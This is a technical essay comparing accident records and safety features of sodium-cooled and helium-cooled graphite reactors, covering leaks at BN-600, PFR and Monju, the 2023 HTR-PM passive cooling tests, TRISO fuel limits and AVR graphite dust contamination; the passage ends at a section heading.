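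With water, the main reaction is

2Na + 2H₂O → 2NaOH + H₂

Sodium reacts with water to form caustic soda and hydrogen. At 500°C, the reaction releases 162 kilojoules per mole (18 grams) of water. One kilogram of water consumes about 1.3 kilograms of sodium, releases 9 megajoules and produces about 56 grams of hydrogen, which can explode if it mixes with air. If there is plenty of hot sodium, the caustic soda breaks down into sodium oxide and sodium hydride, so some of the hydrogen stays in the sodium for a time.

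Concrete also contains water. In 1992 a storage tank at ILONA, a German test facility, leaked 4,300 kilograms of sodium onto unprotected concrete over five hours. The sodium reacted with the concrete to a depth of 39 centimetres, producing hydrogen, which also burned. According to Olivier and colleagues, the fire and the reaction continued for nine hours after the leak stopped.

### The record of leaks

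These counts come from Sauvage and from the operators' papers that the IAEA collected. The figures for BN-350 and BN-600 run to about 1998.

| Reactor | Leaks of sodium | Leaks of water or steam into sodium |
|---|---|---|
| Phénix, France | 32 | 5 |
| BN-350, Kazakhstan | 15 | Numerous, 2 of them violent |
| PFR, Scotland | At least 3 | About 40, 1 of them violent |
| BN-600, Russia | 27 | 12 |
| Monju, Japan | 1 | None known |

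The BN-600 record is the most detailed. Of the 27 leaks, 21 released 10 kilograms or less, and the largest released about 1,000 kilograms. Five of the leaks involved radioactive sodium. The sodium burned in 14 of the leaks, according to two Russian papers in the IAEA volume, although a table in one of them adds up to 15. At Phénix the leaks were small and the operators found them quickly. Sauvage mentions no significant fire there.

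Most of the causes were ordinary. At BN-600, 16 of the leaks came from cracked pipes, valve seals and flange joints. Another four happened while workers were thawing sodium that had frozen in a pipe. Sodium expands as it melts, so workers have to start at the end where the liquid has room. If they start in the middle, the trapped liquid can burst a valve. Two more leaks happened because people made holes in the pipework. In one of these, in May 1994, workers cut into a pipe before its sodium had frozen, and 650 kilograms ran out. Staff errors caused about a third of 61 leaks across BN-600, BN-350 and a smaller Russian reactor.

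Phénix and PFR used type 321 stainless steel, which cracked at its welds after years of heat and load. The French eventually replaced it in the affected pipes.

Steam generators are more delicate than pipes because only thin steel tubes separate the sodium, which is near atmospheric pressure, from steam at about 130 bar. If a tube cracks, water or steam enters the sodium. Sauvage counts three such violent reactions, at BN-350 in 1973 and 1975 and at PFR in 1987. In one of the BN-350 accidents, the staff failed to isolate the damaged steam generator completely, and water kept flowing in. About five hours after trying to drain the generator, they found that heat and caustic reaction products had opened a hole in a drainage pipe and that sodium was leaking into the air.

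### The PFR accident of 1987

PFR, the Prototype Fast Reactor at Dounreay in northern Scotland, produced about 250 MW of electricity. Its designers knew that the weak points of a steam generator are the welds between the tubes and the thick plate that holds them, so they placed all these welds in a gas-filled space above the sodium. The welds still leaked 37 times between 1974 and 1984. Most of the leaks were in the evaporators, where the manufacturer had not heat-treated the welds, which left them hard and under stress. Each leak left caustic residue that cracked neighbouring welds days or weeks later. Washing with hot sodium didn't remove the residue from the finest cracks. The operators eventually spent 14 months fitting 3,000 steel sleeves to bypass the evaporator welds.

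The 1987 accident began below the surface of the sodium, in a superheater, which heats steam further after the water has boiled. Sodium was seeping through the seams of a central steel duct and making the nearby tubes vibrate. One tube rubbed against the duct until about 70 per cent of its wall had worn away, and then it cracked. A later IAEA review estimates that such a leak could have continued at a low rate for minutes or even hours. Nobody noticed because the sodium had no hydrogen monitor and the monitor in the gas space responded too slowly.

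On 27 February, with the reactor at full power, the leak grew to between half a kilogram and one kilogram of steam a second. The rising pressure burst a safety disc, as intended, and the plant shut down automatically in about ten seconds. Valves closed to stop the flow of steam, which had been cooling the tubes from the inside while the reaction heated them from the outside. The tubes then overheated and softened, while the steam still inside them pushed outwards at 40 to 70 bar. In eight seconds 39 more tubes burst, at temperatures above 1,300°C.

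About 150 kilograms of water entered the sodium. By the arithmetic above, this would have produced about 8 kilograms of hydrogen, or 100 cubic metres at room temperature and pressure, and 1,350 megajoules of heat, about what PFR's core produced in two seconds. The pressure in the heat exchanger that separated this sodium from the reactor's own reached about 10 bar, well below the design limit, and the barrier held.

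PFR's safety analysis had assumed that a single tube might break completely. After the accident, engineers assumed that 40 would break over ten seconds. The plant had survived an accident far worse than the one in the analysis, so it clearly had a large margin against pressure. But nobody had corrected the analysis in 13 years of operation, and the automatic shutdown had helped to burst the tubes. American tests confirmed the mechanism. After an initial leak of 454 grams a second, the first neighbouring tube failed within 16 seconds, and 23 failed in all.

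Engineers working on a proposed European reactor later calculated how much time a plant would have to respond to a leak. The neighbouring tubes would last about 50 seconds at a leak rate of 100 grams a second, and about four seconds at 4 kilograms a second.

### The Monju fire of 1995

Monju, a 280 MW (electric) prototype at Tsuruga in Japan, had first produced electricity less than four months before its fire. Its sodium pipes contained thermometers in steel sheaths, each of which narrowed abruptly to a tip about 1 centimetre thick and 15 centimetres long that stuck out into the flow. Sodium flowing past the tip formed symmetrical pairs of eddies that shook it back and forth along the pipe. The designers had applied an American standard meant to prevent such vibration, as Olivier and colleagues note, but had not allowed for the abrupt narrowing.

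On the evening of 8 December 1995, with the reactor at 43 per cent of full thermal power, one of these tips broke off and sodium ran out through the broken sheath. A temperature alarm and a fire alarm sounded at 19:47, followed by a leak alarm. The operators found smoke in the pipe room, judged that the leak was small and began a normal shutdown at 20:00. When they checked again, the smoke was thicker. They tripped the reactor at 21:20, began to drain the sodium at 22:55 and finished at 00:15, almost four and a half hours after the first alarm.

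By then about 640 kilograms of sodium had escaped. The operators were right that the leak was small, at an average of 40 grams a second, but they let it run for hours.

The burning sodium made holes in a ventilation duct and a steel walkway and left a mound of oxide three metres across on the steel floor. Only a large leak would have shut the ventilation fans off automatically, so they carried the smoke into neighbouring rooms. The sodium was not radioactive, an auxiliary system cooled the reactor, and nobody was hurt.

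The state corporation that ran Monju then tried to conceal how bad the damage was by releasing edited video footage and falsifying reports. The cover-up caused more public anger than the fire had. Monju did not restart until May 2010, and a few months later a fuel-transfer machine fell into the reactor vessel. In 2016 the government decided to close the plant.

The length of Monju's shutdown is poor evidence of how dangerous sodium is, because BN-600 recovered much faster from an earlier leak. On 7 October 1993, about 1,000 litres of radioactive sodium leaked from a pipe in BN-600's purification system and caught fire. Some 10 curies of radioactivity escaped from the plant, well below the permitted limit. The reactor was running again on 24 October, and the 17 days included a refuelling that the operators had already planned. Monju's leak was smaller and not radioactive, yet the reactor stayed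 shut for more than 14 years. The concealment probably explains much of that delay, along with the greater public scrutiny that a Japanese operator faced.

### Defences against leaks and fires

The most important defence is the intermediate loop. Neutrons turn some of the sodium that passes through the core into sodium-24, a radioactive form with a half-life of 15 hours. This primary sodium transfers its heat to a second circuit of clean sodium, and only the second circuit goes near water. The accidents at PFR and Monju both happened in the second circuit, which is why neither released radioactive sodium. But the loop adds pumps, heat exchangers and a lot of hot piping that can leak, so designers accept more sodium fires in return for keeping most of them away from radioactive material.

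Hydrogen gives the earliest warning of a leak in the steam generators. PFR's detectors could detect a leak of 0.1 milligrams a second in the gas space, but they were of little use for detecting a leak deep in the sodium. After an alarm, the plant has to quickly cut off the water and release the steam and reaction products.

BN-600's designers divided its steam generators into 24 sections, each with three separate heat exchangers, so that operators can isolate a faulty section and keep the rest running. Only one of its 12 leaks of water into sodium forced the whole plant to shut down. But this arrangement needs far more steel and welds. BN-600 has 27 welds between tubes and plates for every megawatt of heat, compared with 2.3 in the proposed European reactor, and most steam-generator leaks start at welds of this kind.

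Operators can often detect a leak into a room because escaping sodium short-circuits the electric heaters on the pipes. Steel liners keep the sodium off the concrete. At BN-600, covered pans catch spilled sodium and keep air away from it, and the rooms are almost airtight, so a fire can use up the oxygen and go out. Some newer designs put the sodium pipes inside guard pipes filled with nitrogen.

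After the Monju fire, the plant's engineers planned new leak detectors and television cameras, automatic shutdown of the ventilation, and partitions to divide each secondary circuit's area into four zones. They also planned to insulate the walls, because a fire that heats concrete drives water out of it, and the water reacts with the sodium. They estimated that a new nitrogen supply would put out any sodium fire within 15 minutes. But nitrogen also suffocates people, so an operator would first have to confirm that everyone had left.

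Wider drain pipes would cut the time needed to empty the loop from about 50 minutes to 20. Each drain line had two valves in series, so that one valve opening by mistake could not empty the loop. The engineers decided to put the valves in parallel instead, so that the loop would still drain if one valve stuck shut. This makes it more likely that a loop will drain by accident, which would remove one of the ways to cool the reactor.

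Defences against sodium fires often depend on detectors or operators, unlike sodium's low pressure and its ability to circulate without pumps. Guard pipes and covered pans are passive, but draining a loop, closing its ventilation and releasing nitrogen all depend on valves, signals and sometimes the operators' judgement, which was the weak point at Monju.

### Harm to the public and loss of the plant

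Defenders of sodium-cooled reactors reply that these were industrial fires with no radiation casualties, and that BN-600 later ran reliably. They are mostly right about the facts. The IAEA reports that BN-600's large leaks in 1993 and 1994 injured nobody and that the plant averaged about 72 per cent of its full output over its first two decades. According to Sauvage, writing in 2012, BN-600's last reported sodium leak was in May 1994. He also reports that maintenance workers at Phénix received a combined radiation dose of 2.5 person-sieverts over 35 years, which he describes as very low.

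Sodium can cause fatal industrial accidents. In 1994, an explosion killed one person while workers were cleaning leftover sodium from a tank at Rapsodie, a small French fast reactor that had already closed.

The sodium accidents at PFR and Monju did the public no measurable harm, but the same is true of Three Mile Island, so all three should be judged by the same standard. Three Mile Island came much closer to a disaster because its core partly melted, whereas the fuel at PFR and Monju was undamaged. No sodium leak or fire has had consequences anywhere near those of Fukushima, although the world has run far fewer sodium-cooled reactors than light-water reactors.

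A sodium fire could also cause a nuclear accident. Olivier and colleagues consider fires that affect the control room, disable safety systems or stop heat from leaving the reactor. They suggest that fire could be the largest remaining risk in a passively safe reactor, because the other risks would be smaller. The spread of smoke at Monju shows how a fire in one room can reach equipment in others, though the operators could still cool the reactor.

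The record on lost operating time is much worse. Before 1984 PFR never produced more than 12 per cent of its potential output in a year, mainly because of steam-generator leaks. BN-350 also had several poor years because of its steam generators. At Superphénix, a much larger French reactor, a torn membrane in a compressor let air into the argon above the sodium in 1990. This produced at least 300 kilograms of sodium oxide, and removing the impurities took more than ten months. In 1991 about 35 litres of lubricating oil leaked into PFR's sodium, and the reactor stayed shut for 18 months while engineers cleaned the sodium and replaced the pump filters.

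In 1956 Hyman Rickover, the admiral who ran the US Navy's reactor programme, called sodium-cooled reactors "susceptible to prolonged shutdown as a result of even minor malfunctions" (quoted by Sauvage). He was right about the early years of most of the prototypes.

BN-600 is an important exception because it shows that an operator can learn to control sodium leaks. This took about 14 years and 27 leaks, even though the plant's designers had already learned from earlier Soviet reactors. Not every other plant benefited from these lessons. Monju's thermometer sheath broke 19 months after BN-600's last reported leak.

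## Helium-cooled graphite reactors that cool without pumps

Helium doesn't burn or react with water, so a high-temperature gas-cooled reactor (HTGR) can't have a coolant fire like the one at Monju. A small HTGR can also lose its decay heat through the wall of its vessel after the helium stops flowing, and in 2023 Chinese engineers demonstrated this at a commercial plant. But this cooling works only in small reactors, and the graphite in the core reacts with both air and water. Most modern designs also leave out the strong, sealed building that surrounds a light-water reactor and rely mainly on the coatings of billions of tiny fuel particles to contain radioactive material.

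### Where the heat goes

Helium stores very little heat. IRSN's *Review of Generation IV Nuclear Energy Systems* gives its heat capacity as 26 kilojoules per cubic metre per degree, compared with about 4,000 for the water in a PWR. When the helium stops flowing, the graphite has to absorb the heat. A cubic metre of hot graphite absorbs 3,200 kilojoules per degree, and a 600 MW (thermal) core contains about 800 tonnes of graphite.

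The fuel heats up first. Hotter fuel and graphite make the chain reaction less efficient, so it dies away even if the control rods stay out. Unless someone inserts the rods or another absorber, the reaction can restart at low power some hours later, because xenon-135, a fission product that absorbs neutrons, builds up when the power falls and then decays.

Meanwhile the decay heat spreads outwards through the fuel and into the graphite reflector around the core. It then crosses to the steel vessel, which radiates it to cooling panels on the walls of the concrete cavity outside. Water in the panels can circulate by convection and carry the heat out of the building.

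All this happens slowly because the power density is so low. Based on Power Magazine's figure for the HTR-PM, the Chinese pebble-bed reactor used for the 2023 tests, each cubic metre of the core produces only about 32 kilowatts one hour after shutdown. Gaps between the fuel balls make up about two-fifths of the core, so each cubic metre absorbs roughly 2,000 kilojoules per degree and warms by about 60°C an hour. By the same arithmetic, a PWR core without water would warm by nearly 1°C a second.

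In *ORNL Analyses of AVR Performance and Safety*, Cleveland (1985) calculated what would happen if the AVR, the 46 MW (thermal) pebble-bed reactor at Jülich, lost all its helium pressure at full power and its control rods dropped. In the calculation, the hottest fuel warmed by 100°C in the first two hours and peaked at 1,320°C after 17 hours. The heat leaving the inner vessel did not exceed the decay heat until 200 hours into the accident, but the fuel began to cool long before then because its heat was spreading into the cooler graphite and steel around it.

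Cooling the outside of the reactor therefore made no difference to the peak fuel temperature for the first eight days, but it kept the steel cooler. With outside cooling, the inner vessel reached 530°C. Without it, the vessel was at 650°C after 330 hours and still getting hotter. Calculations for the HTR-Modul, the unbuilt German design on which the HTR-PM is based, gave similar results. If every cooling system except the cavity cooling failed, the fuel would peak at 1,620°C and the vessel would reach about 600°C. Losing the cavity cooling as well would not raise the fuel's peak temperature, but it would damage the surface of the concrete. IRSN reports that operators would have about 15 hours to restore the cavity cooling.

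### Why the reactor has to stay small

In a long cylinder that produces heat evenly and loses it through its sides, the centre settles at a temperature above the edge by

ΔT = q / (4πk)

Here q is the heat produced per metre of height and k is how well the material conducts heat. The radius cancels out because in a wider core the heat has further to travel but the same power produces less heat in each cubic metre.

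An HTR-PM module produces 250 MW of heat in a core about 11 metres high. A day after shutdown, the decay heat is about 1.2 MW, or 107 kilowatts per metre. If the core's thermal conductivity is 15 watts per metre per degree, a plausible value for a hot pebble bed, the centre is about 570°C hotter than the edge. A 3,000 MW core of the same height would need a difference of nearly 7,000°C, and its fuel would fail long before that. This estimate is rough because it ignores the heat the graphite is still absorbing, but it shows why a designer can't simply scale the reactor up. A taller core helps, and so does a ring-shaped one, which keeps fuel out of the hot centre. IRSN puts the practical range at 200 to 600 MW (thermal), with the upper end for graphite-block cores.

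Earlier HTGRs lost this advantage as designers made them bigger. Fort St. Vrain in Colorado and the THTR-300 in Germany, which each produced about 300 MW of electricity, did not meet the passive-safety criteria of later designs. German engineers then studied reactors of up to 3,000 MW (thermal) before Siemens proposed a 200 MW module in 1984.

Going back to small reactors is expensive. It takes twelve HTR-PM modules to match the heat output of one large PWR. Each module needs its own vessel, steam generator and blower, and its core has about 30 times the volume of a PWR core of the same power. The Chinese researchers reported in the journal Joule that electricity from the HTR-PM still cost about 20 per cent more than electricity from commercial PWRs. They expect mass production to close the gap.

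Designers therefore have a strong incentive to run each module close to its limit. The Xe-100, an American pebble-bed design, has a planned thermal output of 200 MW. Lyman cites calculations that its fuel could exceed 1,700°C if the helium escaped, and that the output would have to fall to 165 MW to keep the fuel below 1,600°C.

### TRISO fuel and the 1,600°C limit

A TRISO particle has a kernel about half a millimetre across, made of uranium oxide or a similar compound. A layer of porous carbon around the kernel gives the fission gases room to collect, which limits the pressure inside to about 700 bar at the end of the fuel's life. Three more layers surround the porous carbon, first dense carbon, then silicon carbide, then dense carbon again. The silicon carbide is the main barrier to caesium and strontium. Each HTR-PM fuel ball is 6 centimetres across and contains about 12,000 particles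 under a shell of plain graphite.

No manufacturer can inspect every particle, so some faulty ones always go into the reactor. In the last German fuel, about 3 in 100,000 particles were faulty. An HTR-PM module holds roughly 420,000 balls, or five billion particles, so at the German rate it would contain about 150,000 faulty particles from the start. The reactor can tolerate this because each particle contains so little fuel, but a poor batch would weaken the main barrier throughout the core.

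German researchers established the temperature limit by heating used fuel balls for hundreds of hours. Up to about 1,600°C, the fuel particles inside stayed almost leaktight and no more of them failed. Between 1,600 and 1,800°C, failures increased gradually. The fuel therefore does not suddenly melt or burst at 1,600°C, and briefly exceeding that temperature would not be a catastrophe. But the limit applies to a particular kind of ball with a particular irradiation history. *Accident Simulations and Post-Irradiation Investigations on Spherical Fuel Elements* (Freis, 2010) extended the tests to fuel that had run hotter and for longer. IRSN reports that balls previously irradiated at up to 1,250°C released about 100 times as much caesium at 1,600°C as the fuel tested for the HTR-Modul, though the irradiation may have been harsher than in a real reactor.

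The US Department of Energy started its own fuel programme in 2002, partly because earlier American TRISO fuel had released about 1,000 times as much fission gas in normal operation as German fuel. The newer fuel comes in small cylinders called compacts. Lyman, who reviewed the results available up to 2020, points to some high releases:

| Fuel | Temperature | Release |
|---|---|---|
| One uranium oxycarbide compact | 1,600°C | Nearly 10% of its strontium-90 and europium-154 |
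| Some uranium oxide compacts | 1,600°C | Nearly 1% of their caesium |
| Some uranium oxide compacts | 1,700°C | 10% of their caesium, before the testers stopped early |
| Chinese fuel for the HTR-PM | 1,770°C | More than 5% of its caesium-137 |

Lyman compares the caesium figures with Fukushima, where a few per cent of the caesium in the cores escaped into the environment. The comparison is unfair to the HTGR because the compacts were heated in a furnace at a uniform temperature. In a real accident, only the hottest part of the core would approach 1,600°C, and cooler graphite and steel would trap some of the caesium that escaped from the fuel. Lyman also selected the high results, leaving out the Chinese fuel, which released little at around 1,600°C.

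But his evidence does count against the claim that every particle perfectly contains its own radioactive material. It also makes the Xe-100's 1,700°C more worrying, because releases rise steeply between 1,600°C and 1,700°C. The tests also have a significant gap because iodine-131, which causes much of the early radiation dose in a reactor accident, has a half-life of eight days and had largely decayed before the testers could heat the fuel.

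Many of the thermometers failed in the final American irradiation tests, and in 2019 one capsule released so much radioactivity that the operators had to isolate it. Investigators suspected at the time that air or water had got into the capsule.

### The HTR-PM tests of 2023

The HTR-PM at Shidao Bay in Shandong has two reactors driving one turbine. Engineers from Tsinghua University tested one in August 2023 and the other in September, and Zhang and colleagues published the results in Joule in 2024. Each reactor was producing 200 MW of heat when its test began. *The pebble bed reactor at the Shidaowan nuclear power plant*, an assessment by Germany's reactor-safety institute, GRS, gives the rating of each reactor as 250 MW, so the tests started at 80 per cent of full power. Power Magazine gives the size of a module as 200 MW instead.

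The engineers cut the electricity to the helium blower and the feedwater pumps and isolated the steam generator, which left the reactor with no normal way to lose heat. The control rods dropped automatically. Instruments recorded the temperatures of the main components for 50 hours. Duckett reports in *Chinese nuclear reactor completes world-first passive cooling test* that temperatures rose early on to around 900°C, then fell and levelled off. NucNet says that temperatures were stable within 36 hours.

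Duckett compares the 900°C peak with the fuel limit of 1,620°C, but the instruments measured the temperature of the reactor's structures, not the fuel. Nobody can attach a thermometer to a moving ball in the middle of a pebble bed, so fuel temperatures have to be calculated with a computer model that matches the measurements elsewhere. One calculation for an HTR-PM module that loses its flow but keeps its pressure puts the hottest fuel at about 1,165°C. That is far below the limit, so the fuel was very likely safe. Some caution about the model is warranted because fuel in the AVR ran much hotter than its operators had calculated.

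The tests were also milder than the accident that sets the design limit. The engineers kept the helium pressurised to protect the equipment, and pressurised helium circulates through the core by convection and evens out the heat. If a pipe broke and the helium escaped, this effect would almost disappear. GRS says simple calculations show passive cooling would be enough in that case too, but the 2023 tests did not demonstrate it.

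Some of the harsher tests were done on smaller reactors. *Preparation, conduct, and experimental results of the AVR loss-of-coolant accident simulation test* (1991) calls the AVR the only nuclear plant deliberately subjected to loss-of-coolant conditions without emergency cooling. The method was partly artificial, since the plan Cleveland describes was to spend three days shutting down and depressurising the reactor, then restart the chain reaction at low power to imitate decay heat. In Japan, the operators of the HTTR, a 30 MW (thermal) reactor with graphite blocks, stopped all the helium circulators at full power and kept the control rods out. The Japan Atomic Energy Agency (JAEA) describes this as a simultaneous loss of shutdown and cooling. OECD NEA's *Loss of forced coolant LOFC joint project extended to 2027* dates the latest test in the series to March 2024.

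Together, these tests are strong evidence that a small HTGR survives a loss of pumps and power. The main gap in the evidence is how a full-sized module behaves after losing its helium pressure. GRS objected to calling the whole reactor inherently safe, citing the IAEA's advice. The main remaining accidents are those in which air or water enters the core.

### Air in the core

Hot graphite reacts with oxygen and gives off heat:

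C + O₂ → CO₂

Graphite's reaction with air becomes significant above about 500 to 600°C, and much of the core is hotter than that even in normal operation. But a cubic metre of air can burn only 0.1 to 0.2 kilograms of graphite, so burning one tonne takes 5,000 to 10,000 cubic metres. After the helium has escaped, air enters slowly through a single break. Two breaks, one high and one low, could create a chimney effect that draws air up through the core. GRS considers this relatively unlikely, and the designers of earlier HTGRs did not plan for graphite fires.

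The fuel would also withstand air for some time. In German experiments at 1,100°C, air moving by natural convection took about 100 hours to burn away the graphite of the balls and the outer carbon of the particles. Silicon carbide starts to degrade in air between 1,300 and 1,400°C. An analysis for the HTTR modelled a break in the main pipe, after which the core oxidised for 30 hours before it cooled enough for oxidation to stop. The calculated radiation dose was 6.3 millisieverts, about two and a half years of natural background.

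IRSN was not fully satisfied with this, because the HTTR analysis used release assumptions from LWR fuel. IRSN also warned that oxidation concentrated on the graphite supports could make the core collapse, and that nobody had studied what would happen if the vessel failed.

Specialists still disagree about whether reactor-grade graphite can "catch fire", meaning that its oxidation produces enough heat to sustain itself. Lyman quotes researchers who call this physically impossible and others who think it could happen in extreme situations. Even without a self-sustaining reaction, decay heat can keep the graphite hot enough to oxidise. The damage depends more on the air supply, so operators could stop it by closing the breaks or filling the cavity with an inert gas. They would probably have many hours to do this, if radiation levels allowed them to get close.

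### Water in the core

Water is more likely than air to enter the helium circuit, because in most HTGRs the steam is at a much higher pressure than the helium. If a steam generator tube breaks, water or steam flows into the helium, as it would into the sodium in a sodium-cooled reactor. In the AVR, the steam was at 73 bar and the helium at about 11 bar.

Water slows neutrons better than graphite does, so the first effect is that reactivity rises. Steam also attacks hot graphite:

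C + H₂O → CO + H₂

This reaction absorbs heat, which helps cool the core, but both gases it produces are flammable. The steam also raises the pressure and washes radioactive deposits off the metal surfaces. If the safety valves open, some of that material leaves the circuit. IRSN considers the size of such a release poorly understood.

In May 1978, a steam generator tube in the AVR leaked about 27 tonnes of water into the helium circuit. The steam generator sat above the core, inside the same vessel. The leak was slow, and the reactor survived and later ran again until 1988. The accident is evidence that a pebble-bed reactor can tolerate a gradual leak into a core that is not at its hottest. It is much weaker evidence about a sudden leak at full power, when the water would add more reactivity and corrode the graphite more.

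In later designs such as the HTR-PM, the steam generator has its own vessel, lower than the core, so leaked water tends to collect away from the fuel. The designers of the HTR-Modul also limited the uranium in each fuel ball so that the heating of the core could offset the reactivity that water adds. An HTGR can do without active systems when it loses its cooling, but it still needs them to limit the amount of water that enters. Moisture detectors have to sense the leak, and the plant then has to stop the blowers, isolate the steam generator and insert the rods.

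Fort St. Vrain showed that much smaller quantities of water could disable a plant. Its helium circulators had water-lubricated bearings, and the water repeatedly leaked into the helium. Drying out the reactor required long shutdowns, and the moisture corroded components. In June 1984, 6 of the 37 pairs of control rods failed to drop when the reactor tripped, and the operators had to drive them in. IRSN concludes that moisture may do little harm to the graphite but can put the control rods at risk. A control rod failure was more serious at Fort St. Vrain than it would be in a small module, because Fort St. Vrain depended on a working shutdown system to stay safe if it lost its coolant. The owners closed the plant in 1989, 13 years after it first supplied the grid, because of the cost of correcting its defects.

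The bearings were a poor choice that later designers could avoid, and the HTR-PM's blowers use magnetic ones. The steam generator is harder to avoid in a plant with a steam turbine. IRSN nevertheless concluded that a reactor based on the latest HTGRs could be markedly better than current LWRs at preventing core melt, if its designers strengthened the defences against air and water getting in. It also noted that such accidents are easier to model than a core melt.

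### Whether to build a pressure-tight containment

Functional containment relies on a set of barriers, mainly the TRISO coatings, instead of a building that can hold pressure. The typical HTGR building has filters and relief valves and lets gas out in an accident. In 2018, commissioners at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission unanimously approved a staff proposal to develop criteria for functional containment.

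Leaving out the stronger building saves money, but there is also a safety argument for it. Steam from an LWR accident condenses, which lowers the pressure in the containment. Helium doesn't condense, so a sealed building would stay under pressure. Many hours later, as the fuel approached its peak temperature, that pressure would push radioactive material out through any small leak. Designers prefer to let the first burst of helium, which should be nearly clean, escape up the stack and then close the valves. Radioactive material that leaves the fuel afterwards stays in a building with almost no pressure to drive it out, which GRS notes makes it easy to filter.

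The weak point is the first burst of helium from a broken pipe, which is released unfiltered. Its radioactivity depends on how much radioactive dust has settled in the helium circuit over years of operation. IRSN estimates that an HTGR produces between a few kilograms and 100 kilograms of dust a year, but the HTR-Modul's safety analysis assumed that a broken pipe would release only one kilogram. IRSN called this value very low and said that it needed reassessment, particularly for larger breaks. Helium also leaks from the circuit in normal operation. The HTTR was estimated to lose about 75 per cent of its helium this way each year.

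Lyman objects that this approach depends on the fuel performing as intended, and that a strong building would protect the public if the fuel failed because of a bad batch, an unexpected hot spot or sabotage. In 2019 the commissioners also approved a draft rule that would let developers shrink or drop emergency planning zones based on safety features such as TRISO fuel. The building and the emergency zones are both there in case the fuel fails, so confidence in the fuel is a poor reason to remove both.

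For a slow heat-up with no other damage, the designers have the better argument, because a vented building would probably hold back more radioactive material than a pressurised one with leaks. Lyman's case is stronger for accidents involving a large break in a dusty circuit, or water that forces the safety valves open. IRSN suggested a compromise based on the THTR-300, which kept the rooms around its helium circuit at lower pressure than the rest of the building. Similar rooms could buffer the first burst of helium and dust, which the fuel coatings cannot stop.

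## Graphite dust and overheated fuel in the AVR pebble-bed reactor

The first burst of helium from a broken pipe carries contamination out of the cooling circuit, and the AVR's circuit was heavily contaminated by the time the reactor closed in 1988. Rainer Moormann estimated in *A safety re-evaluation of the AVR pebble bed reactor operation*, published in 2008 by the Jülich research centre, where he worked, that the circuit had collected several per cent of a full core's caesium-137 and strontium-90. This was orders of magnitude more than predicted, and he estimated that much of it was on loose graphite dust. He blamed the contamination mainly on fuel that had run more than 200°C hotter than calculated. Until then it had usually been blamed on poor early fuel, and that explanation would be much less worrying for later pebble-bed reactors.

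### How the balls make dust

The AVR's core held about 100,000 graphite balls. They moved down to a tube at the bottom, and machinery returned them to the top until their fuel was used up. A ball took six to eight months on average to pass through the core. On the way it rubbed against other balls, the walls and the machinery, and this wore away some of its graphite.

The designers expected the balls to slide easily because graphite is a good lubricant. But researchers had discovered in 1948 that graphite needs moisture, or less effectively oxygen, to lubricate well. According to Moormann's *AVR prototype pebble bed reactor*, dry helium can increase friction up to tenfold and wear more than 10,000-fold, though his article for Nuclear Engineering International gives a fourfold increase in friction. Earlier experiments on the flow of graphite balls had not shown this because oxygen was present.

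Moormann (2008), in *Fission Product Transport and Source Terms in HTRs*, estimates that rubbing produced about 5 kilograms of dust a year, or 50 to 80 kilograms over the reactor's life. An oil leak in 1982 may have added as much again, when 120 litres entered the circuit and broke down into up to 75 kilograms of carbon. In 1971 the operators also let in 100 cubic metres of air by mistake, which peeled perhaps 8 kilograms off the balls. Rubbing may therefore account for only about half of the AVR's dust. The HTR-PM uses magnetic bearings, so it should avoid most of the oil.

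At the end of the AVR's life, the average dust particle was 0.6 micrometres across. Particles this small can stay in the gas for an hour or more and are hard to filter. Earlier measurements had found particles of about 5 micrometres, so the finest dust may have come from the oil.

### How caesium and strontium get into the dust

When fuel leaks in a pressurised-water reactor, most of the caesium dissolves in the water, and a purification plant traps it in resin. Helium can't dissolve metals, so caesium and strontium settle on whatever surface they reach. Measurements in the AVR suggest that 85 to 95 per cent of the caesium in the hot helium settled each time the gas went round the circuit, mostly in the steam generator. A purification plant that treats only a small part of the gas therefore can't remove much of the caesium.

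Graphite dust absorbs these metals very well, mainly because the balls contain about 10 per cent coke, left over from the binder that holds the graphite together. Coke absorbs over 100 times as much caesium as graphite. In a test at 1,100°C, material from the balls absorbed about 13 times as much caesium as an ordinary nuclear graphite. While the material stays in the core, it helps by holding back caesium that has escaped from the fuel particles, but the absorbed caesium also makes the dust more radioactive.

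The safety report for the AVR's dismantling assumed that 75,000 gigabecquerels (GBq) of caesium-137 and 110,000 GBq of strontium-90 had reached the circuit. That is about 2 per cent of the caesium-137 and 3.5 per cent of the strontium-90 in the core, if the AVR's core contained as much of each per megawatt as the unbuilt HTR-Modul's would have. A 1979 calculation had predicted a strontium release of 20 GBq a year at the reactor's highest normal temperature, which comes to about 400 GBq over two decades.

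How much of this was on the dust is less certain. Jülich's engineers had thought the dust held only 10 to 15 per cent of the caesium and strontium, because they assumed the rest had stuck to bare metal. Moormann argues that a carbon layer covered nearly all the metal and would have absorbed most of what settled there. Part of his evidence is that wiping a blower nozzle removed as much radioactivity as stripping off its metal surface. He concedes that the blower had recently been under water, which may have washed some of the radioactivity away.

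The dust samples do not establish how much of the caesium was in the dust. The most radioactive dust sampled from the steam generator in 1986 contained 100 GBq of caesium and 400 GBq of strontium per kilogram. At that concentration, 150 to 200 kilograms of dust would hold more than half of the estimated strontium but only about a quarter of the caesium. Dust elsewhere may have contained more caesium per kilogram, and some of the caesium had soaked into the graphite above the core.

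Moormann also says that the AVR's circuit was more than 100,000 times as contaminated, relative to its power, as those of German pressurised-water reactors. This comparison is somewhat unfair because it leaves out the caesium in the water reactors' resin, which by his figures holds several hundred times as much as the water. Including the resin still leaves the AVR several thousand times worse, but the water reactors have this large advantage partly because operators can collect what leaks and take it away.

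### What a sudden loss of pressure could carry out

Very little dust floats in the helium during normal operation. To test how easily they could stir up the dust, AVR engineers ran the blower at 1,500 revolutions a minute after a shutdown, then doubled its speed in less than a minute. The amount of dust in the gas rose by a factor of 50 to 100, even though the blower was still slower than in normal operation. At 4,000 revolutions a minute, it rose by a factor of 200 to 400. The dust took an hour or two to settle.

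These tests still moved only a small share of the dust. A break in a large pipe would produce much stronger forces. The closest evidence for its effects comes from Peach Bottom, an American HTGR with fixed fuel, where leaking oil had coated the metal with carbon. In two-minute tests on samples of this metal, gas flowing with the force of normal operation removed at most 1 per cent of the caesium and strontium, and gas with five times that force removed between 2 and 25 per cent. Engineers had planned to depressurise the AVR in its last year and measure what came out, but they never ran the experiment.

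For a safety analysis, Moormann assumes that a quarter of the deposits could escape. In the AVR that would be nearly 19,000 GBq of caesium and 27,500 GBq of strontium. He calculates that German rules for accidents that a plant must be designed to withstand would let a reactor with a fence 100 metres away release at most 30 GBq of caesium or 0.4 GBq of strontium near ground level. The AVR did have a gas-tight containment, because its designers originally expected to use uncoated fuel. Newer pebble-bed designs usually leave it out.

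### How the engineers found the overheating

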